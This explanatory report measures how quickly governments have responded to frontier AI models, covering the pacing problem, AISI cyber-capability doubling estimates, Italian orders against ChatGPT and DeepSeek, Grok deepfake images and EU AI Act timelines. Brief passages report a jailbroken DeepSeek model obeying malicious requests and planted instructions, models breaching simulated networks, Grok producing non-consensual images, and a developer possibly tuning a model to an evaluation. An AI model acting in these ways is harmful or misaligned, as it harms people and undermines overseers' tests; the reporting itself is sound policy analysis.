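# How quickly governments respond to new frontier AI capabilities, and what that means for regulation

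## What counts as a response time, and why law was expected to lag

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, developers have brought out stronger models every few months. Governments have responded with public statements, tests, requests, orders to single companies and laws. Some responses came months or years after the model, but by 2026 some came within days, or before the public could use the model. Speed matters for regulation because a rule that takes two years to write will apply to models that did not exist when drafting began.

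A government's response time is the number of days from a stated capability event to a stated official act, and it is negative if the act comes first. The event can be the developer's staff discovering a new ability, the developer disclosing it, or the developer releasing the model. More than one official act can also count as the response.

Official acts also differ in legal weight. The lightest is a statement, such as a minister's letter, which binds nobody. Next is an evaluation, in which a government body tests the model; this is called pre-release testing if it happens before the public can use the model. In a request, a government asks the developer to delay or restrict something, and the developer may refuse. An order binds one company. A general rule, which an agency makes under its existing powers, binds every company in its scope. The heaviest is a statute, which needs a vote of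 the legislature. Lighter acts take less time almost by definition, so comparing a ministerial letter from 2026 with a statute from 2023 would suggest a dramatic acceleration even if governments had not become any faster at either.

### One invented model, eighteen response times

Suppose the staff of an imaginary company discover on 3 March 2031 that their unreleased model can break into corporate networks. The company tells the government and the public on 7 April and releases the model on 5 May. The government takes every step on the ladder, in order.

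| Official act | Date | Days from discovery | Days from disclosure | Days from release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minister's statement | 9 April 2031 | 37 | 2 | −26 |
| Government evaluation finished | 21 April 2031 | 49 | 14 | −14 |
| Request to limit access | 28 April 2031 | 56 | 21 | −7 |
| Order to the company | 12 May 2031 | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| General rule | 1 December 2031 | 273 | 238 | 210 |
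| Statute takes effect | 5 May 2033 | 794 | 759 | 731 |

The minister can truthfully claim to have acted 26 days before the model's release, and a critic would also be right that the same government's law took two years.

The choice of starting event also determines whose delay the number measures. Of the 37 days between discovery and the minister's statement, 35 passed before any official knew there was something to respond to, so those 35 days are the company's delay. The time in the last row also depends on the choice of end event. A legislature may pass a statute long before its duties begin, so counting to the vote would give a shorter time than counting to the date of effect.

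### Two arguments that law comes too late

Scholars of technology expected something like the bottom rows of that table long before frontier models existed. This expectation is usually called the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Writers on AI tend to cite two works for it, a 1980 book by David Collingridge and a 2011 chapter by the law professor Gary Marchant. The two works make different arguments and recommendations.

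Collingridge argued that early in the life of a technology, society can still change it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He gave the example of the car, whose design and use would have been easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, a great deal else depended on the car.

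Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, puts the argument into steps. One can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences or by reacting to them as they unfold. Both fail, prediction because early forecasts are unreliable and reaction because the technology has by then become rigid. Collingridge therefore preferred decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. Croy objects that choosing the most correctable path already takes some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. This seems right, since nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy concludes that foresight comes in degrees. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

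The dilemma therefore assumes that a new technology brings unknown harms. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, disputes this. It finds that most of the major successes involved risks whose mechanism people already understood, however new the technology was. Frontier models are a mixed case. A model that finds and exploits software flaws does harm in a way that security agencies have dealt with for decades. But the article also lists artificial intelligence among the diffuse, weakly defined technologies whose risks depend on how people use them, a group it counts among the hardest to manage.

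Collingridge also assumes that control slips away as a technology spreads, but the speed varies. According to the same article, nuclear power stayed controllable partly because the danger was confined to a small number of facilities with competent operators. A frontier model that one company keeps on its own servers is in a similar position, for a while. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a comparison of closed frontier models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight model at hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months. Once an open-weight model catches up, governments can no longer contain the capability through an order to the original developer. Collingridge was thinking of decades between "too early" and "too late", but for this kind of capability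 the gap may be under a year.

Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technologies are developing at an accelerating pace while the legal system is, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock, regulation ossified and courts slow. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight. The chapter is from a book Marchant edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. According to ASU News' *Professors co-edit book about lag between technology development, oversight*, the book's proposals include a framework convention for emerging technologies, institutional reform, and "soft law", meaning voluntary standards and codes.

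Faster legal tools are a large part of the answer if Marchant is right, but if Collingridge is right, they mostly move the decision to a point where officials know less. Bengio and colleagues call the same problem in AI policy the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Pre-release testing is relevant to both arguments because it lets officials start responding earlier and gives them some of the knowledge they lack.

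Marchant assumes that a rule needs replacing when the technology changes. That depends on what has changed and what the rule refers to.

### Releases and doublings during a two-year rule

The release cycle is the time between one frontier model and the next from the same developer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) dates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to November 2025 and Opus 4.6 to February 2026, about three months apart. OpenAI has released models at a similar rate or faster. AISI reported on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December, covers three successors: GPT-5.6 Sol and the two in the title. That is three new models in at most eight months, or an average of about 81 days or less between releases.

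If a developer releases a model about every 100 days, a rule that takes 24 months (730 days) spans seven of its releases, or fourteen if two developers keep to the same cycle. This count understates progress a little, since a model can improve without a new name. AISI had already published results for one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when it received a later version, which completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before.

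Counting releases does not show how much better each model is. The British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) gave a figure for the pace of improvement in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April. They wrote that AISI judged frontier model capabilities to be doubling every four months, whereas it had previously found a doubling every eight months. They did not say which measure of capability was doubling.

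*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of hacking task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI assembled self-contained tasks in which the model has to find and exploit a security weakness. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then ran the models with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes), worked out the task length at which each would succeed 80% of the time, and fitted an exponential curve through the horizons of the best model at each date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

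In February 2026 this method gave a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the 8 months estimated in November 2025. Leaving out any single model changes the result to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the ministers' four months is slightly outside that range. They may have rounded, or they may have had Mythos Preview in mind, which beat the trend by a wide margin, as GPT-5.5 did soon afterwards. Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the data of METR, a research non-profit that applies the same idea to software engineering. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months since 2024 from the firm Lyptus Research, which used a 50% success threshold.

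These differences compound over the time it takes to prepare a rule. If a rule takes T months to prepare and the horizon doubles every d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in that time. The table below applies this formula to a rule that takes 24 months, using a model with a starting horizon of 16 minutes as an illustration.

| Doubling time | Source | Doublings in 24 months | Growth factor | 16 minutes becomes |
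| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | Kendall and Jarvis | 6 | 64 | 17 hours |
| 4.7 months | AI Security Institute, February 2026 | 5.1 | 34 | 9 hours |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 4.2 | 19 | 5 hours |
| 8 months | AI Security Institute, November 2025 | 3 | 8 | 2 hours |

Halving the doubling time squares the factor, so the ministers' figures of eight and four months give factors of 8 and 64. The top row also goes beyond what AISI's tasks can measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the token cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

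The damage someone could do with a model depends on who can use it, how well the targets defend themselves and whether defenders find the same flaws first. Task length is a poor guide to that damage, so a factor of 64 does not mean 64 times the risk. AISI states that its evidence does not show how these abilities carry over to defended, real-world systems.

Danger can also arrive in steps that a smooth curve hides. The Zero Energy test of December 2026 simulates a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. For someone defending such a network, the change from never to always matters more than any multiple of task length. (AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the result describes what the models can do and says little about what a member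 of the public could get them to do.)

### Rules that do not mention a capability

If a legislature had written AISI's task set into law in 2025, with special duties for any model that passed half of the eight-hour tasks, the threshold would have stopped separating one frontier model from another within a year or so. A duty to report serious incidents to the authorities within a fixed number of hours would have worked better, because it applies equally to a model with a 16-minute horizon and one with a 17-hour horizon.

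*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a well-designed legal system rarely needs to change for a new technology, because the underlying wrongs stay the same ("Fraud is still fraud"). It also warns that premature regulation may lock in early designs. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) says that law adapts through amendment and through judges' interpretation of existing words, but concedes that AI systems markedly unlike today's would bring the pacing problem back.

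Counting AI laws can be a misleading way to measure lag. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 US federal documents on AI and found finance and healthcare thinly covered relative to how vulnerable experts judge them to be. They warn that this does not prove a gap in protection, because their collection typically leaves out general laws that may already apply.

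The case for relying on existing law is strong where a court can repair the harm afterwards, but weaker for decisions about whether to release a model. Fraud law lets victims sue, but it doesn't give officials the right to see a model before its release. The pacing problem is mostly about how long it takes to create that right.

### Splitting the lag into parts

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) offers indicators for measuring the delay more finely. Liu is mainly concerned with how embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, will affect work and wages, but several of the indicators apply to frontier models with little change.

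Reporting latency is the time it takes for a deployment and its effects to become reliably visible to the authorities. Measuring it requires dated reports from companies, which Liu says should include the model version, the provider, the site, the tasks affected, the system's operating hours and aggregate figures on the workforce. Institutional response time runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, so measuring it requires a record of when officials confirmed the signal and when they acted. Distributional adjustment time runs from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of help. Measuring it requires local labour statistics and the dates on which help reached people. Coverage is the share of deployments that the reports capture. It is awkward to measure because that requires an estimate of the deployments nobody reported.

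Liu also uses a strict definition of the response that ends the measured time. A response counts if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

In the invented case of 2031, the minister's statement does not count as a response under this test, and neither does the request, because the company could have refused it. The first act that clearly counts is the order of 12 May, 70 days after discovery. The company told no one for the first 35 days, government testers took the next 14 to verify the claim, and the order came 21 days after their result. A disclosure duty would shorten the first period, more or better-prepared testers would shorten the second, and a legal power already in place would shorten the third.

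Liu points out that a government may respond quickly to everything it sees and still lag badly if it sees only a small share of what companies deploy. A body that tests frontier models would have the same problem if it produced results quickly but had access to only some of the developers.

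## November 2022 to January 2026: from four months after ChatGPT to days after DeepSeek and Grok

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued urgent orders against both OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after the release of ChatGPT, it told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It gave DeepSeek a similar order on 30 January 2025, ten days after the company released its R1 model. Both orders relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data. Because the authority, law and power were the same, the two cases are about as close to a controlled comparison of response times as the period offers. However, the gap between 120 days and ten shrinks considerably when we account for what prompted each order.

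### The order against ChatGPT

OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 the service leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later Pasquale Stanzione, president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an order against ChatGPT on his own, under a provision for urgent cases in the authority's internal rules. Il Foglio (2023) explained that such an order lapses unless the authority's four-member panel confirms it within a month. The panel confirmed Stanzione's order on 8 April.

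Besides the leak, the Garante complained that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), its final decision in the case, also recalls allegations that some of what ChatGPT wrote about people was false, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although it meant the service for people over 13. All of this had been the case since November, so the 120 days mostly reflect how long it took for someone to look. The authority already had the power to act and was willing to use it. On 2 February 2023, when ChatGPT was 64 days old, it had issued an urgent order against Replika, a virtual companion chatbot.

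The order took effect on receipt and gave OpenAI 20 days to explain itself. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records. The day after the order, the lawyer Etienne Wery (2023) called it poorly reasoned in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* and said it missed the fundamental questions that AI raises under the GDPR.

The ban worked better as an opening move in a negotiation. OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April and held a video call with the panel on 5 April. Six days later the panel agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice for people whose data it had used in training, whether or not they used ChatGPT. It had to give them a way to object, and a way to have false statements about them corrected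 or deleted. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to add an age gate, which relied on the age users typed in. The other two measures, a public information campaign and a plan to verify users' ages, had later deadlines.

ChatGPT was available again in Italy by 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had made its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find and added a form that let EU residents refuse the use of their data for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

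### The fine that a court annulled

The investigation went on for another year and a half. On 2 November 2024, 703 days after ChatGPT's release, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. One violation was OpenAI's failure to run an information campaign that the panel had demanded in April 2023.

By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish data protection authority had formally recognised on 15 February 2024. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", once a company has a main establishment in the EU, that country's authority leads on cross-border cases. The Garante had sent the continuing violations to Ireland, but argued that it could still punish those that had ended before February 2024. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, rejected this distinction. It accepted that the Garante had lawfully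 opened the sanctions procedure in January 2024, but held that the whole file should have gone to Ireland once the subsidiary was recognised, because there was no final decision yet. The court annulled the fine on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and did not examine the rest, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* points out. Its judgment therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law when it launched ChatGPT.

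*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal analysis from June 2026, objects that the court explained how Italy lost jurisdiction over the case but not how Ireland could have gained it. The conduct ended before any Irish establishment existed, so Ireland had no connection with it, and possibly no authority can punish it. The objection is serious, and the analysis suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

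The Roman court was not asked to review the emergency order of 2023. That order was quick and thinly reasoned, but it changed the product within a month, whereas the fine that the Garante imposed after a slower and more detailed process has so far had no effect. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations in 2023, but the Italian fine was the only final decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI. When that commentary appeared in March 2026, the Garante was still waiting for the court's reasoning and had not decided whether to appeal.

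### What the ban did to Italian programmers

The ban was sudden and applied to one country, so economists could use it as a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They compared how activity changed after the ban among users in Italy and among the others over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all three countries. Their preferred measure was the number of releases, which are finished versions of programs that developers publish for others to install.

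Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile were about half as likely as usual to publish a release on the first two working days of the ban. Over the next three working days, the rate was back to normal. The ban had no effect on users who listed no affiliation. On the first working day, Italian Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get round a block by hiding the country a user is in, were 52 percentage points above what data from other EU countries predicted. Over the week, about 9% more people in Italy used hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that the programmers had probably lost time getting round the ban and then gone back to work.

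The halving was small in absolute terms. On a given day about 24 in every 1,000 users published a release, and the estimated fall was 12 in 1,000. For the roughly 960 Italians with an affiliation in the sample, this comes to about a dozen fewer releases a day, with a margin of error from about two to about twenty. Broader measures of coding output showed no significant fall.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper, including its 50% figure, with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and looked at the four working days on either side of the ban. They found no significant overall effect on output, apart from a small drop in "closed issues" (bug reports and requests that someone had dealt with). Less experienced users did slightly better after the ban. They were about 10% more likely to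 produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One explanation is that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing beginners down, but Kreitmeir and Raschky acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been distracting them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period in *Beyond Code* and got a different result. They analysed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity, measured by new projects, code contributions and proposed changes, by 6.4%. It also reduced developers' use of new programming languages by 8.4%. They argue that four days are too few to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. That is a fair criticism, but over four months, unrelated differences between Italy and the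 other two countries are also more likely to affect the results. The two teams also disagree about whether the ban helped or hurt beginners, whose productivity fell most in the longer study.

Together, the studies suggest that the ban reduced Italian programmers' output by a few per cent at most while it lasted, and possibly by no measurable amount. The ban covered only one product, and programmers could easily get a VPN or use rival tools such as GitHub Copilot. Both studies use only public code from one site, so their results don't show how the ban affected translators, students or call centres. Neither team put a value on the privacy that the ban was meant to protect, so the studies can't establish whether it was worth it.

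### Washington's first responses

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the White House began with a meeting on 4 May 2023, 155 days after ChatGPT's release, between Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July, day 233, seven companies voluntarily committed to steps including testing their models for safety before release and sharing information about risks. On 30 October, day 334, President Biden signed an executive order that used a defence production law to make some developers report their safety test results to the government. China also issued rules for generative AI in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act.

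The companies faced no set penalty for breaking their commitments. The executive order had legal force but lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. The order probably would not have affected R1, because its reporting requirement started at 10^26 training operations, far more than DeepSeek needed.

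### DeepSeek: ten days, or 455

R1 made DeepSeek famous almost at once. By late January the company's app topped Apple's US download chart, and Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns* links its success to a $1 trillion fall in world markets.

On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China, according to *IA*, the Garante's press release of the same day. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer, according to Security Affairs' *Italy’s data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*. It replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had withdrawn its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante considered this reply wholly insufficient and issued its order on 30 January.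 A more cooperative reply might have delayed the order by several weeks.

This time the full panel made the decision. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) finds that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate, published a privacy policy only in English and without the required detail, stored data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires, and appointed no representative in the EU. The order imposes a "definitive" limitation even though the investigation is still to be completed. It also dates DeepSeek's privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order itself, a mistake that suggests haste.

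Italians had been able to use DeepSeek's web chat since 2 November 2023, and the app came out on 15 January 2025, according to a decision by AGCM, Italy's competition authority. Both dates precede the release of R1, so they complicate the usual count of the response time.

| Chatbot | Starting event | Date | Days to the Garante's order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Release | 30 November 2022 | 120 |
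| ChatGPT | Data leak | 20 March 2023 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | Web chat reachable from Italy | 2 November 2023 | 455 |
| DeepSeek | App released | 15 January 2025 | 15 |
| DeepSeek | R1 released | 20 January 2025 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | Garante's questions | 28 January 2025 | 2 |

The ChatGPT order also came ten days after the news that seems to have prompted it. The Garante was no slower to issue an order in 2023 than in 2025, but by 2025 it was quicker to treat a popular chatbot as its concern. ChatGPT had a huge audience by January 2023, yet the Garante did nothing about it until the leak. In 2025 popularity was enough to make it act, without any leak or scandal involving Italian users. But popularity is a poor signal for when to act, because the web chat had been open to Italians for almost fifteen months and could have been breaking the same rules the whole time.

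The second order also had less effect. After the first, OpenAI blocked users in Italy and then negotiated its return. DeepSeek complied only in part. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the app was gone from the stores, but people who had already installed it could still use it, and the website still worked. The company had removed the app before the order arrived, so it is hard to say what the order added.

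In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as continuing and DeepSeek as effectively excluded from Italy. "Effectively excluded" seems too strong, because the competition authority was settling how DeepSeek should inform Italian consumers even while another authority prohibited it from processing their data. Cordone's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the competition authority closed a separate case against DeepSeek on 16 December 2025, after the company promised to give users clearer information about its chatbot's errors.

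The judgment on OpenAI's fine may weaken the remaining European cases. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel. They can do so because the company has no establishment in the EU. *Establish, Then Escape?* argues that if DeepSeek opened one and had it recognised a month before a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would defeat that fine and every other one still pending.

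### Device bans in weeks, a technical evaluation in eight months

Other governments acted against DeepSeek in the same weeks, mostly by telling their own staff not to use it.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did | Days from R1's release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 January | US Navy | Told personnel not to use DeepSeek | 4 |
| 31 January | Taiwan's digital ministry | Barred government agencies from using it | 11 |
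| 31 January | Governor of Texas | Banned it on state government devices | 11 |
| 4 February | Australian government | Banned it on federal government devices | 15 |
| 5 February | South Korea's industry ministry | Blocked access for staff, as other ministries soon did | 16 |
| 15 February | South Korea's privacy commission | Had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of the app | 26 |
| By 17 March | Bureaus of the US Commerce Department | Banned it on staff devices | 56 |
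| 30 September | CAISI | Published a technical evaluation | 253 |

Governments could take most of these actions quickly because, like any employer, they can decide what their employees install without passing a new law or proving a violation. Only the South Korean suspension affected the general public, and it ended on 28 April, after DeepSeek had changed its privacy practices. People who already had the app could keep using it during the suspension.

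Parts of the US Commerce Department banned DeepSeek about six months before the department's own AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its results. Officials did not need to test the model, because they were mainly worried about where users' data went and whether the Chinese state could obtain them. DeepSeek's privacy policy was decent evidence for that, and anyone could read it on the first day. The Garante's order relied on the same policy, the company's reply and a check of whether the app and website were still available.

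CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, security and political bias. When testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the same version were, on average, twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their task. These findings are good reasons for caution, but they could not have led to the bans, because nobody had the figures in February and the updated version only came out in May.

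The distinction matters because R1 is an open-weight model. A ministry that runs its own copy sends no data to China, so the main argument for the bans does not apply, though the jailbreaks and planted instructions are still a problem. In February 2025 officials had reasonable grounds for keeping the app off government phones, but much less evidence about whether the model itself was safe to use.

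### Grok's images of real people

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress people in photographs, including children. Grok posted the results publicly, so governments could see the evidence without examining a privacy policy or running a test.

Regulators already knew about this kind of abuse. In its account of its 2025 work, the Garante (2026) reports that complaints about deepfakes led it to open an inquiry, which found numerous services that could imitate real people's voices and images. The Garante then issued a formal warning to users of such services, naming Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff. The warning did not require xAI to change anything.

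Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia followed a day later, roughly two weeks after the surge began. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. It had contacted the company a week earlier and given it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

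X had begun to restrict Grok by then. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after 12 days, and Indonesia conditionally lifted its own on 1 February, after 22. It is hard to say how much the two blocks influenced X's changes, because the British and European inquiries and a great deal of public anger also put pressure on the company in the same week as the blocks.

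The British and European cases were always going to take longer. A temporary block required only evidence that Grok was producing the images, which anyone with an account could see. To fine X, a regulator has to show that the company failed in a legal duty, for example by not assessing the risks before it introduced the feature. Most of the evidence for that is in X's files, and the Digital Services Act sets no deadline for finishing such a case.

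## 2021 to 2026: laws that took years, with reporting deadlines counted in hours

The regulators that moved quickly against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok mostly relied on existing privacy and platform laws. Writing a law about the models themselves took the EU much longer. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

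### From proposal to enforcement in 1,929 days

The 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by what people use it for. It banned a few practices outright and placed most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose chatbot did not fit this scheme. The member states' governments had started adding clauses on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released, but in their joint position of 6 December 2022 they left the details for the Commission to settle later. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed specific duties for developers of the underlying models, and that December the two sides agreed on the rules that now apply.

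Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which in practice means it is among the most capable, its developer must also secure it, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives cyber offence, loss of control and chemical or biological incidents as examples of such harm.

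| Step | Date | Days from proposal | Days from ChatGPT's release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 | −588 |
| Parliament adopts its position | 14 June 2023 | 784 | 196 |
| Parliament and governments agree | 8 December 2023 | 961 | 373 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 1,198 | 610 |
| Duties for model developers begin | 2 August 2025 | 1,564 | 976 |
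| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 1,929 | 1,341 |
| Many high-risk duties begin, after the 2026 amendment | 2 December 2027 | 2,416 | 1,828 |

More than half of the 1,341 days between ChatGPT's release and the start of enforcement came after the Act became law. Legislators chose that delay because the Commission needed time to staff its new AI Office, which supervises the models, and outside experts had to write a code of practice explaining how developers could comply. The code came out on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began. The Act itself entered into force 610 days after ChatGPT's release. That is fairly quick for a statute of this size, and was possible because a bill was already under negotiation.

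For the first year, developers had duties but the Commission had no formal way to enforce them. The AI Office could only engage informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during that year. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), so the panel was not in place for the first 303 of the 365 days.

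### An amendment in 250 days

The EU can legislate faster than it did with the original AI Act. The Commission announced the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*. That took 250 days, about a fifth of the time the original Act took. The European Parliament's resolution on the text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 16 June.

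The package passed quickly in large part because it postponed duties that were about to begin. Many high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. If the package had taken a week longer, those duties would have started on schedule. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

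The same package also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The Commission proposed the package before the wave of Grok images in late December 2025, and legislators added the ban during negotiations. The ban became law about seven months after those images appeared and took effect after about eleven. As it had after ChatGPT, the EU responded to a new capability by adding to a bill it was already debating. This saves a lot of time, but it only works if a suitable bill is under debate when the capability appears.

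### The parts of the Act that can move faster

The legislators knew they could not amend the Act for every new model, so they gave the Commission several powers to act without them.

One concerns the definition of a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can change this number, or add other indicators, through a delegated act, a rule it adopts itself within limits set by the legislature. It first consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, so an outdated threshold does less damage than it would in a law with a fixed cut-off.

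Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. The Commission may therefore hear about a model while its developer is still training it, though the notification doesn't show what the model can do.

The 60-member scientific panel is a second route. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the developer. Springlex (2025), an unofficial copy of the panel's rules, adds that at least a simple majority of the members must support it. With a full panel, that means 31 people. The Commission may then use its investigative powers after informing a board of member-state representatives,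 but Article 90 does not oblige it to act.

The remaining powers form a sequence, though the Commission can skip some of the steps.

| Step | What the Commission needs | Time set by the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information | A stated purpose and legal basis | Commission chooses the developer's deadline |
| Evaluation of the model | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Commission chooses the deadline for access |
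| Urgent interim measure | First evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | A finding that this is necessary and appropriate | None; a dialogue may come first |
| Fine | Preliminary findings and the developer's reply | At least 21 days for the reply |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the source code and weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) when it evaluates a model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing, since the developer might otherwise use them to adjust the model to the test.

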